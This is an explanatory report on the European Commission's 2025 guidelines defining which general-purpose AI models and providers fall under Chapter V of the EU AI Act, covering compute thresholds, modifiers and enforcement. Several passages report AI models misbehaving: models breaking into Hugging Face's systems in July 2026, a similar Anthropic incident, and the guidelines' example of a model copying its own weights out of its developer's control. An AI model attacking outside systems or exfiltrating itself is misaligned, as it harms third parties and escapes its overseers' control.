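# The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI: how non-binding guidance shapes duties under the AI Act

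## What the Commission may decide under the AI Act, and by which instruments

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended it. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, typically large language models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own systems.

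On 18 July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, setting out in about 35 pages which models and companies it considers subject to Chapter V of the AI Act. The guidelines are not binding on those companies, but they matter because the Commission is also the only authority that enforces the chapter.

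### Two tiers of duties, one enforcer

The provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. It makes no difference if the provider sits outside the Union, except that it must then appoint a representative inside it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 53*, part of the Commission's online edition of the law, lists four duties that fall on providers:

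- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightholders' reservations of their rights;
- publish a summary of the content used for training, following an official template.

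Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic technical information public, are exempt from the two documentation duties. They must still put the copyright policy in place and publish the summary, because releasing a model under an open licence discloses little about its training data.

Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model exceeding this threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents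 and protect the model against cyberattack. Providers of these models must meet the Act's documentation requirements even if they release the model as open source.

Member states and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act as a whole, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026). But Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which covers general-purpose AI models (reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). National market surveillance authorities may ask the Commission to use those powers but have no equivalent powers. The Commission acts through its AI Office and, since 2 August 2026, can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

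### The instruments, from statute to guidance

The Commission has several ways of giving the Act more detail. They differ a good deal in who can stop them.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can stop it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Commission proposes, Parliament and Council amend and adopt | Parliament or Council | Everyone within its scope, and the Commission |
| Delegated act | Commission, after consulting member-state experts | Parliament or Council, by objecting | Everyone within its scope |
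| Implementing act | Commission | Normally a committee of member states | Everyone within its scope |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with the AI Office facilitating | AI Office and AI Board can find it inadequate | Nobody by law; signatories commit themselves |
| Guidelines | Commission, involving the AI Board | Nobody outside the Commission | No provider |

A delegated act lets the Commission supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 97* requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state before adopting a delegated act, and to notify Parliament and the Council as soon as it has adopted one. Either institution can then block the act by objecting within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time. That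 power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal.

Under Chapter V, the Commission can use delegated acts to change the systemic-risk thresholds and add benchmarks (Article 51(3)), update the criteria for designating models (Article 52(4)), set measurement methods for the technical documentation (Article 53(5)) and amend the lists of what that documentation must contain (Article 53(6)). Article 97 lists no power to amend or supplement the definitions in Article 3, so the Commission cannot use a delegated act to define what a general-purpose model is.

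The Commission has also been selective in using the powers it does have. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, in which the Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority and set aside the systemic-risk criteria and energy reporting. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

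Implementing acts have the narrower purpose of making a law apply in the same way everywhere. Member states control how the Commission uses them. Article 98, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 98 Committee Procedure*, provides for a committee to assist the Commission and refers to the examination procedure in Regulation 182/2011. Under that procedure, national representatives vote on the Commission's draft. If they reject it by qualified majority, the Commission cannot adopt it unless an appeal committee reverses the result. If Parliament objects that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, the Commission must review the draft but need not withdraw it.

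The Commission needs implementing acts to set its enforcement procedures. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes one such draft, which covers how the Commission will evaluate models, how it will select outside experts to help, and what safeguards apply in proceedings that may end in a fine. Although these rules concern procedure, they still go before a committee.

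The code of practice is voluntary. Independent experts delivered it to the Commission on 10 July 2025, and it lists concrete measures for meeting the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Once the AI Office and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) have assessed the code as adequate, providers can show compliance by adhering to it. Those that do not adhere must show compliance by other adequate means. The code serves only until harmonised standards exist. Those standards carry more legal weight, because a provider that follows them has a presumption of conformity. The Commission could also approve the code by implementing act, giving it general validity across the Union, but the committee would then have to give its opinion on the draft act.

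Of these instruments, guidelines have the least legal force. The Commission writes them, and no committee can veto them, nor can Parliament or the Council. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports on an even less formal document, a set of frequently asked questions in which the AI Office gives its view on points that companies raised in webinars and consultations.

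### What the Act leaves open

Chapter V depends on two questions that the Act does not answer in a form that a company can apply.

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model only in broad terms. Article 3(63) describes it as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and fits into a variety of downstream systems. This definition contains no number and no test that a developer could run. Recital 98 is a little more specific, though recitals explain a law and are not operative rules. Under that recital, models with at least a billion parameters that have learned from large amounts of data by self-supervision should count as sufficiently general. This helps with the obvious cases, but much less with a smaller model or a large one that does a single job well. The European Commission justifies its own criterion by arguing that many actors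 have to work out for themselves whether they are providers, and need conditions that are simple to check.

The other open question is when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider. Companies routinely fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on additional data. Under recital 97, this can produce a new model, and recital 109 limits the modifier's duties to the modification itself, but neither recital specifies how large the change must be. On the text alone, a firm that adapts an openly available model to its own customer-service records might need a copyright policy and a public training summary, or it might have no duties under Chapter V. The Act defines "substantial modification" only for AI systems, not for models.

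Parliament and the Council wrote the systemic-risk threshold into Article 51(2) and gave the Commission a delegated power to adjust it, so either Parliament or the Council can veto a change. The compute figures for the lower tier and for developers who modify existing models appear only in the guidelines. The Commission set these figures alone and can change them alone, and they determine whether many smaller developers have any duties under the chapter.

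### Whether Article 96 covers these questions

The Commission cites Article 96(1) as its basis. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96* gives the current wording. The Commission must issue guidelines on the Act's "practical implementation", and after the words "in particular" come seven topics:

- the requirements for high-risk AI systems and the duties of companies along their supply chain;
- prohibited practices;
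- substantial modification;
- the transparency duties in Article 50;
- the relationship between the Act and other EU law;
- the definition of an AI system;
- the overlap with product-safety rules, a topic that the Digital Omnibus added, with a deadline of 1 August 2027.

The list does not include the definition of a general-purpose model, the position of those who modify one, or any provision of Chapter V. The guidelines therefore rest on the general opening words, which seem sufficient because "in particular" marks the list as a set of examples. The list does include the definition of an AI system, which also suggests that legislators saw applying a definition as part of "practical implementation". It is harder to claim that Parliament and Council specifically asked the Commission to settle who falls under Chapter V. When they rewrote this article in 2026, a year after the guidelines appeared,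 they neither added the subject nor excluded it, and their silence is weak evidence for either side.

The same amendment requires the Commission to "involve the Board" when it issues guidelines. This gives member states a formal role but not a veto. They can also request an update under Article 96(2), but the Commission writes the new text.

### From consultation to publication

The AI Office held a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025. Its paper, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), carried a disclaimer that it was a working document and did not prejudge the final decision. Hundreds of stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission also drew on a pool of experts at its Joint Research Centre, the in-house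 science service, which advises the AI Office on how to classify models.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation paper with the final guidelines, shows that the Commission first proposed a compute threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models, a tenth of the final figure. The Commission explains in a footnote that several of the smaller models it had used as reference points came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it decided these were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The Commission thus made a substantive choice about who has legal duties without a vote in any other institution.

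The Commission presented an earlier version of the guidelines to member states at the AI Board on 30 June 2025 and published the final text on 18 July, less than three months after opening the consultation. It consulted the public although Article 96 does not require it to. The Commission moved quickly because the duties were going to apply on 2 August with or without guidance. Companies had fifteen days between the publication of its final view of who was a provider and the date they had to comply, although the power to fine was still a year away and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027.

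### Which version is current

The title page calls the document an annex to a Communication on the "approval of the content" of draft guidelines. This wording belongs to a two-step procedure that the Commission has used for other guidelines under the Act. According to the covering texts of the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) and *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the Commission approves the content immediately and formally adopts the guidelines later, when all language versions are ready. The guidelines apply only from their formal adoption.

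The general-purpose guidelines are available in all 24 official languages on the Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), next to the Communication approving their content. The page lists no separate act of formal adoption. It also lists no revision or correction, although the text approved in July 2025 refers readers to paragraph 60 for a threshold that is in paragraph 63. If the formula from the other guidelines also applies here, the missing adoption act leaves a formal step unresolved. This does not seem to concern the Commission, whose policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes the guidelines as issued and as a guide to its enforcement.

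The Commission's page gives the guidelines a single publication date, 18 July 2025, so the 2025 text is the one to read. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, dates them to 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another. The first of these looks like a mistake in the year. The Commission has set no date for a review, but in paragraph 116 it undertakes to revisit the guidelines when practical experience, technology, enforcement or court rulings make that necessary. It also reserves the right to amend or withdraw them.

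### Paragraph 9

The guidelines are "not binding for providers of general-purpose AI models", and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively (paragraph 9). In the same paragraph, the Commission describes the guidelines as its interpretation of the Act, "on which it will base its enforcement action", but promises to assess each case on its facts.

These statements are legally compatible. An authority must interpret a statute to enforce it, and companies benefit from knowing that interpretation in advance. But the disclaimer means less here than in other guidelines under the Act. The European Commission wrote its transparency guidelines partly to assist "competent authorities", many of them national bodies that make their own decisions and might interpret a provision differently. The Commission alone enforces Chapter V, so a provider that disagrees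 with its interpretation has to persuade the Commission or go to court.

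## Which models and companies the guidelines bring under the rules

The Act defines general-purpose AI models by their generality and the range of tasks they can perform, which developers cannot easily measure. The European Commission therefore looks at how much computation went into training a model and what kind of output it produces, both of which developers can check.

### The 10^23 criterion

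Under paragraph 17 of the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text. The Commission calls this criterion indicative, and paragraph 20 allows exceptions. A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and an exceptionally versatile model is general-purpose even if it doesn't meet the criterion.

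The Commission's examples of exceptions are all narrow models that meet the compute criterion but fall outside the rules. A speech transcriber and a music generator, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, are outside Chapter V if they can do nothing else. No example shows a model below the threshold that still counts as general-purpose. The Commission's April 2025 consultation paper also listed a model trained only on code as out of scope, because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final text omits this example, so a company with a dedicated coding model now has less guidance.

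For large language models of the usual type (dense transformers), developers can estimate training compute with a standard formula:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. The factor 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change. In an annex, the Commission applies the formula to real models, which it does not name. Two of them fall on either side of the line:

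- Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its compute is 6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12 ≈ 7.5×10^22 FLOP, below the line.
- Model C has 0.6 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. Its compute is 6 × 0.6×10^9 × 36×10^12 ≈ 1.3×10^23 FLOP, above the line.

Recital 98 points to models with at least a billion parameters, so parameter count alone would suggest the opposite result for both models. The recital also mentions a large amount of training data but gives no figure. The Commission chose compute because it combines size and data in one number, which explains the result for Model C. The result for Model A is harder to explain, because 3.3 trillion tokens is a lot of data by most standards. According to the Commission, 10^23 FLOP was typical in mid-2025 for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data, so what counts as "large" depends on industry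 practice.

What counts as industry practice depends on which models one looks at. The Commission based its original proposal of a 10^22 FLOP threshold on four models, two of which took only 3×10^21 and 2×10^22 FLOP to train. It dropped these two from the final list as unrepresentative research models and added six others, all above 10^23. Model A, which is on both lists, was above the threshold proposed in April but is below the final one set in July.

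Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% with any method, so the developer of a model near the threshold could honestly report a figure above or below it. One example is Model B, an image generator. The consultation paper estimated its compute at 1.2×10^23 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 56% of peak speed. The final annex assumes 50% and gives about 10^23.

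The Stack's news report on the guidelines, *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might exceed that threshold.

### A protein model that misses the criterion

The output condition excludes some models that are versatile within a single science. ESM3, for example, designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that ESM3 could make several steps towards a biological weapon easier, though they base this on their own judgement, not on experiments. They want its developer to be required to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but under the Act only a general-purpose model can be classified as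 having systemic risk.

ESM3 produces protein sequences and structures, not human language. Qureshi and colleagues doubt that the Commission means "language" to include protein sequences, and they seem to be right. The Commission justifies the language condition on the grounds that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it lists models of "physical systems" among its examples of narrow models. The Act is less clear. Recital 98 does not mention language, recital 110 mentions biological risks, and Annex XIII, which contains the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, includes biological sequences as a type of input and output.

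The smallest version of ESM3 may also fail the compute condition. Qureshi and colleagues give a figure of 1.07×10^24 FLOP for this version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, 771 billion training tokens and freely downloadable weights. But the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per training token gives only about 6.5×10^21. The published figure would fit the 98-billion-parameter version much better. If it does belong to that version, the small one misses both the compute and language conditions, unless its training went through the data more than fifteen times. Removing the language condition would then bring in only the largest version, which users can reach only through an interface with safety filters, and leave out the small one, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most because anyone can run it.

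The Commission could still cover ESM3 without changing the guidelines, because paragraph 20 lets it treat a model as general-purpose even if the model does not meet the criterion. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission apply the Act's definition directly and then designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, though they would prefer that it also revise the guidelines. The Commission would have to show that designing, completing and annotating proteins amounts to a "wide range of distinct tasks". Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle whether tasks within one field can qualify.

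### Compute as a proxy

A more general objection is that compute measures what went into a model, not what it can do. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response to the consultation, calls capability evaluations the best metric and warns that a compute threshold can cover too many models while missing large performance gains from relatively little compute. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, can produce such gains. The Commission does not count the larger model's training towards the smaller one's total, so the smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability while staying below the threshold.

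The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" but defends its use on practical grounds. In April 2025 it considered benchmarks "too immature" for reliable classification. The industry response largely accepts the use of compute for the near term, preferring it to data volume or investment, but asks for a capability test as an optional alternative. The Commission did not include one, though it may consider benchmarks in future. A company can already use paragraph 20 to argue from its model's actual capabilities.

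The industry response also opposed counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data, calling it infeasible to isolate. The Commission made a partial concession. For the systemic-risk threshold, developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including samples they discard, unless the data is publicly accessible. Below that tier, only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts.

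### The one-third rule for modifications

The Act does not specify how large a modification must be to make a company a provider. The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's model, called a downstream modifier, to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

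CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, treats significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb. The distinction could matter for a company that fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards, which might take very little compute and still change the model's systemic risk.

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 8×10^9 × 15×10^12 = 7.2×10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for modifiers is a third of that, or 2.4×10^23 FLOP. A company that fine-tunes this model on 10 billion tokens uses 6 × 8×10^9 × 10^10 = 4.8×10^20 FLOP, which is one five-hundredth of the threshold. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the company would need a third of the original's tokens, or 5 trillion, to reach it. The Commission chose a relative threshold because it wanted to treat modifiers of small and large models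 equally.

The consultation paper had proposed a fixed threshold of a third of 10^22 FLOP, which the same company would have reached with about 70 billion tokens. A summary of the draft, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), stated that no publicly available model met even that threshold. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the final criterion at present and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

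If the model has no systemic risk, a modifier that changes it enough to count as a provider need only document the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need only cover the additional data.

### When the modifier does not know the original's compute

A modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used. The industry response raised this problem, noting that under the draft code of practice, providers were expected to disclose the figure to authorities but not to downstream companies. To address this, the Commission set a fallback threshold for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

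| Original model | Training compute (FLOP) | Line if the modifier knows this | Line if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C from the annex | 1.3×10^23 | 4.3×10^22 | 3.3×10^22 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2×10^23 | 2.4×10^23 | 3.3×10^22 |
| Hypothetical model with systemic risk | 5×10^26 | 1.7×10^26 | 3.3×10^24 |

A company that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model therefore usually faces a lower cutoff, because the fallback assumes that the original only just reached the threshold for its class. The cutoff falls by a factor of seven for the 8-billion-parameter model and by a factor of fifty for the hypothetical model with systemic risk. The company that fine-tunes on 10 billion tokens stays below even the lower cutoff, but a company planning a much larger modification has good reason to ask the original developer for the figure. Orrick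 expects original providers to consider adding terms on modifications to their licence agreements.

### Modifying a model with systemic risk

Crossing the one-third threshold has heavier consequences if the original is a model with systemic risk. Under paragraphs 70 and 71, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties. The Commission specified in its consultation paper that the modifier would have to carry out a new risk assessment of the whole modified model. The final text does not repeat this, but it does not limit the duties to the modification either.

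The Act's own presumption, in Article 51(2), applies only to models above 10^25 FLOP. Footnote 6 of the guidelines lists modification as a separate trigger for notification, so the Commission has added a case that is not in the Act. *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Model Guidelines*, a note on the consultation paper by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, warned that the draft might in some instances go beyond what the Act requires. The firm did not specify which, but the draft already included a presumption of this kind.

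The new trigger probably adds less in practice than it seems to. According to the annex, a developer who starts from existing weights must count the compute that produced them. A modified version of a model above 10^25 FLOP is therefore also above 10^25, and the Act's presumption already covers it. The trigger matters mainly where the Commission has designated a smaller model as having systemic risk. If such a model took 6×10^24 FLOP and the modification 2.5×10^24, the total is 8.5×10^24, which is below the Act's threshold, so the presumption comes from the guidelines alone.

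The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 2×10^24. The total of 1.1×10^25 exceeds the Act's threshold, but the modification uses less than a third of the original compute, so the rule does not make the company a provider. The original developer did not have to assess systemic risks either, because its model was below the threshold. The consultation paper had a separate rule for this case. The industry response asked the Commission to remove it, arguing that it would burden small companies for minor changes and discourage safety modifications. The final guidelines do not contain it. The Commission could still decide, on the facts, that the modification had significantly changed the model's systemic risk.

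A provider that notifies the Commission can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards do not support the provider's argument at this stage, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

### What counts as one model

Applying the one-third rule depends on being able to tell what the model is and who has changed it. The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. It argues that the unclear boundary between models and systems makes it hard to decide whether a company has modified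 a model or only the system around it, and therefore which duties the company has. It proposes defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and treating other components, such as the interface, as part of the system.

The Commission addresses this difficulty by interpreting "model" broadly. Under paragraph 23, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general capabilities, and everything the provider does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. The consultation paper would have treated a provider's own modifications as creating a new model if they were large enough. Under the final guidelines, only another company's modifications can create a new model.

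This broad reading also affects older models, because paragraph 109 applies the August 2027 deadline for models already on the market to their entire lifecycle. A provider that continues developing an old model therefore seems to keep the later deadline, however much compute it adds, unless it starts a new large pre-training run.

It can also be unclear who modified a model, for instance when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's interface. The Commission assesses this case by case and suggests that control over the model's weights may be an important factor.

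### Models that reach the EU through another company

The Commission also treats some developers as providers even though they have never supplied anyone in the EU. Suppose a Canadian developer supplies a model to a Brazilian software company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in Spain. Under paragraphs 58 and 59, the model is then on the EU market. The Canadian developer is its provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU, including as part of other companies' systems. If it has excluded them, the Brazilian company becomes the provider.

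The exclusion is new. The consultation paper treated the upstream developer as the provider regardless of any such exclusion. The change lets developers stay outside the Act, but it shifts the duties to the companies they supply. The Brazilian company would have to document how someone else trained the model and summarise training data it may never have seen. It also fits the Act's definition of a provider poorly, since it neither developed the model nor had it developed. The Commission reasons that all general-purpose models used in the Union should comply with the Act, so each needs a company responsible for it.

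### Models that stay in-house

Recital 97 exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission turns this exemption into a positive rule by listing internal use as an example of placing a model on the market if that use is essential for a product or service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. The consultation paper had quoted the recital but given no such example.

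The inference is reasonable, because the exemption would be pointless if the Act covered no internal use. But Article 3(10) requires the "supply" of a model in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that uses a model only in-house does not obviously supply it to anyone. A recital cannot normally override the wording of an article, so a company could contest this example.

The law is least clear for the most advanced models. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but Article 3(63) excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market. The final guidelines do not mention the sentence in Recital 97. Orrick points out that the AI Office had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation.

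In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes OpenAI's finding that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. The paper argues that companies cannot assume such models fall outside the rules. It also points to AI companies' use of their own models in AI research. Under the Commission's wording, using an unreleased model to build the next commercial one might count as a process essential for providing a product, but the guidelines do not address this case.

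## How guidance without binding force changes what companies do

Suppose a company has trained a language model with 5×10^23 FLOP and thinks the model is too limited to count as general-purpose. The company can rely on its own reading of the Act and prepare no documentation. But if it is investigated, it must convince the Commission that the model is an exception, and it risks a fine if it fails, so many companies will find it cheaper to write the documents.

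### The cost of disagreeing with the Commission

The size of that risk depends on the powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026. It can impose fines, demand documents and other information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the market. Fines are capped at 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with €5 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million, three times its turnover. However, the Act requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate.

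The Commission cannot fine a company merely for ignoring the guidelines. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the permitted grounds, which include infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information and refusing access to a model. The company must also have acted intentionally or negligently, and the guidelines could help show whether it did. A company that knew the Commission's interpretation and departed from it without a good argument would struggle to claim an innocent mistake, and the Commission would struggle to call a company negligent for following the guidelines. This is an inference from the article's wording, and the Commission has not announced it as a policy.

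A company does get to respond first. The implementing act on procedure entered into force on 10 August 2026 and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, covers access to the file and written observations on the Commission's preliminary findings. The company can use those observations to challenge the Commission's interpretation of the Act, but it submits them to the Commission itself.

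Most disagreements will probably never become formal cases. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient. The guidelines may carry more weight in such a dialogue than in a formal case, because a dialogue need not produce a decision that the company could challenge.

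### Expectations of conduct

The guidelines describe how the Commission wants providers to behave, although their title refers only to the scope of the obligations. The clearest example concerns companies that have not signed the code of practice. The Act requires them to show compliance by other adequate means but does not prescribe a format. In paragraph 95 of the guidelines, the Commission adds that these providers "will have to report" their measures to the AI Office. It also expects them to explain why the measures are enough, for instance through a gap analysis, which would have them compare their measures with the code even though they declined to sign it.

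The European Commission has since made this report part of its administrative routine. Its page for providers lists five kinds of documents that they should submit through EU SEND, its secure platform. For notifications, requests for reassessment and reports of serious incidents, the page cites articles of the Act. For safety frameworks and model reports, it cites the code of practice. For the reports from providers that haven't signed the code, it cites only Section 5.1 of the guidelines, which are not binding, although the general duty to demonstrate compliance comes from the Act.

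Companies also have a practical reason to sign the code. In paragraph 95, the Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing. It promises to focus on whether signatories adhere to the code, and it may reduce their fines in view of the commitments they have carried out. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for that chapter. This approach is sensible, since an authority with limited staff should scrutinize most closely the companies it knows least about, but it puts pressure on companies to sign a code that the Act leaves voluntary.

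The Commission also uses the guidelines to extend a reporting duty. Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents", but the Act defines this term only for AI systems, by listing events such as deaths, serious harm to property or breaches of fundamental-rights law. In paragraph 103 the Commission applies the same list to models and adds serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. Its examples include cyberattacks and a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control. A theft of model weights would therefore require a report even if nobody had been harmed yet. It is less clear whether the text covers an attack by a model on another company, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, though this is arguably a breach "related to the model".

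Other expectations are softer. The AI Office encourages providers to cooperate with it informally while they are training a model, and expects providers of systemic-risk models to report proactively. It also asked companies that expected difficulty complying in August 2025 to explain how and when they would comply.

### Where the Commission asks for less

Some passages favour companies. The Act requires providers of models that predate August 2025 to take "the necessary steps" by their later deadline, but does not specify them. The Commission tells these providers in paragraph 111 that they need not retrain a model or make it unlearn data if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such case in the copyright policy and the training summary.

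How much this concedes is debatable. Article 53 requires documents and a policy but does not mention retraining, so the Commission may only be confirming what the Act already implies. Tolerating gaps in the training summary is a larger concession, because the Act requires the summary and makes no exception for lost records. Companies have no reason to contest it, but rightholders who want to know whether a model learned from their work might. They can use a complaint tool that the AI Office has opened to the public, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office would presumably assess a complaint about an older model in light of the same paragraph.

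The Commission promises leniency on two further points. It will give "particular consideration" to companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, and it will take into account that there are few outside evaluators of models and that their methods are inconsistent. These statements leave companies' duties unchanged but show how strictly the Commission intends to enforce them, which may matter just as much to a developer deciding whether to launch in Europe.

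### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler writes from the recipients' side, as a lawyer whose firm represents providers.

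The Commission did not name the recipients, but a spokesman said there were more than 30, in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes how the Commission chose them, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The Commission sent the copyright questions to developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not replied to informal inquiries. It sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models but not all, because it was already in close contact with several of them.

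The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how companies protect their models, including the physical infrastructure, from theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

It is not entirely clear whether the Commission can fine a company for ignoring such a letter or must first repeat the request. According to Euractiv, the Commission first repeats the request and can fine the company only if it again fails to answer. This resembles EU competition law, where a company may decline to answer a "simple request" but not one that the Commission makes by formal decision. The AI Act does not make this distinction. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply" the information, and the letter must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete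 or misleading answers. Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine, without mentioning a second letter.

There is no direct evidence that the requests relied on the guidelines. Article 91 requires each letter to state its legal basis, which has to be the Act, and Virkkunen described the questions to Euractiv in terms of the Act's own duties. The guidelines may have mattered earlier. Before asking a company why it has not published a training summary, the Commission must decide that the company provides a general-purpose model, and the only practical test it has published for that is in the guidelines. Mätzler infers from the letters that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked the criteria for general-purpose models and systemic risk. But the largest developers would meet those criteria under any reading of the Act. The guidelines would have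 mattered only for recipients near the threshold, and the Commission has not said whether there were any.

The Commission's tone hardened in the following weeks. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Virkkunen spoke publicly about the requests at a summit in Dublin, and Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The AI Office wrote to the two companies because it found the documents they had volunteered about their models' break-ins insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and the guidelines do not settle the question for unreleased research models.

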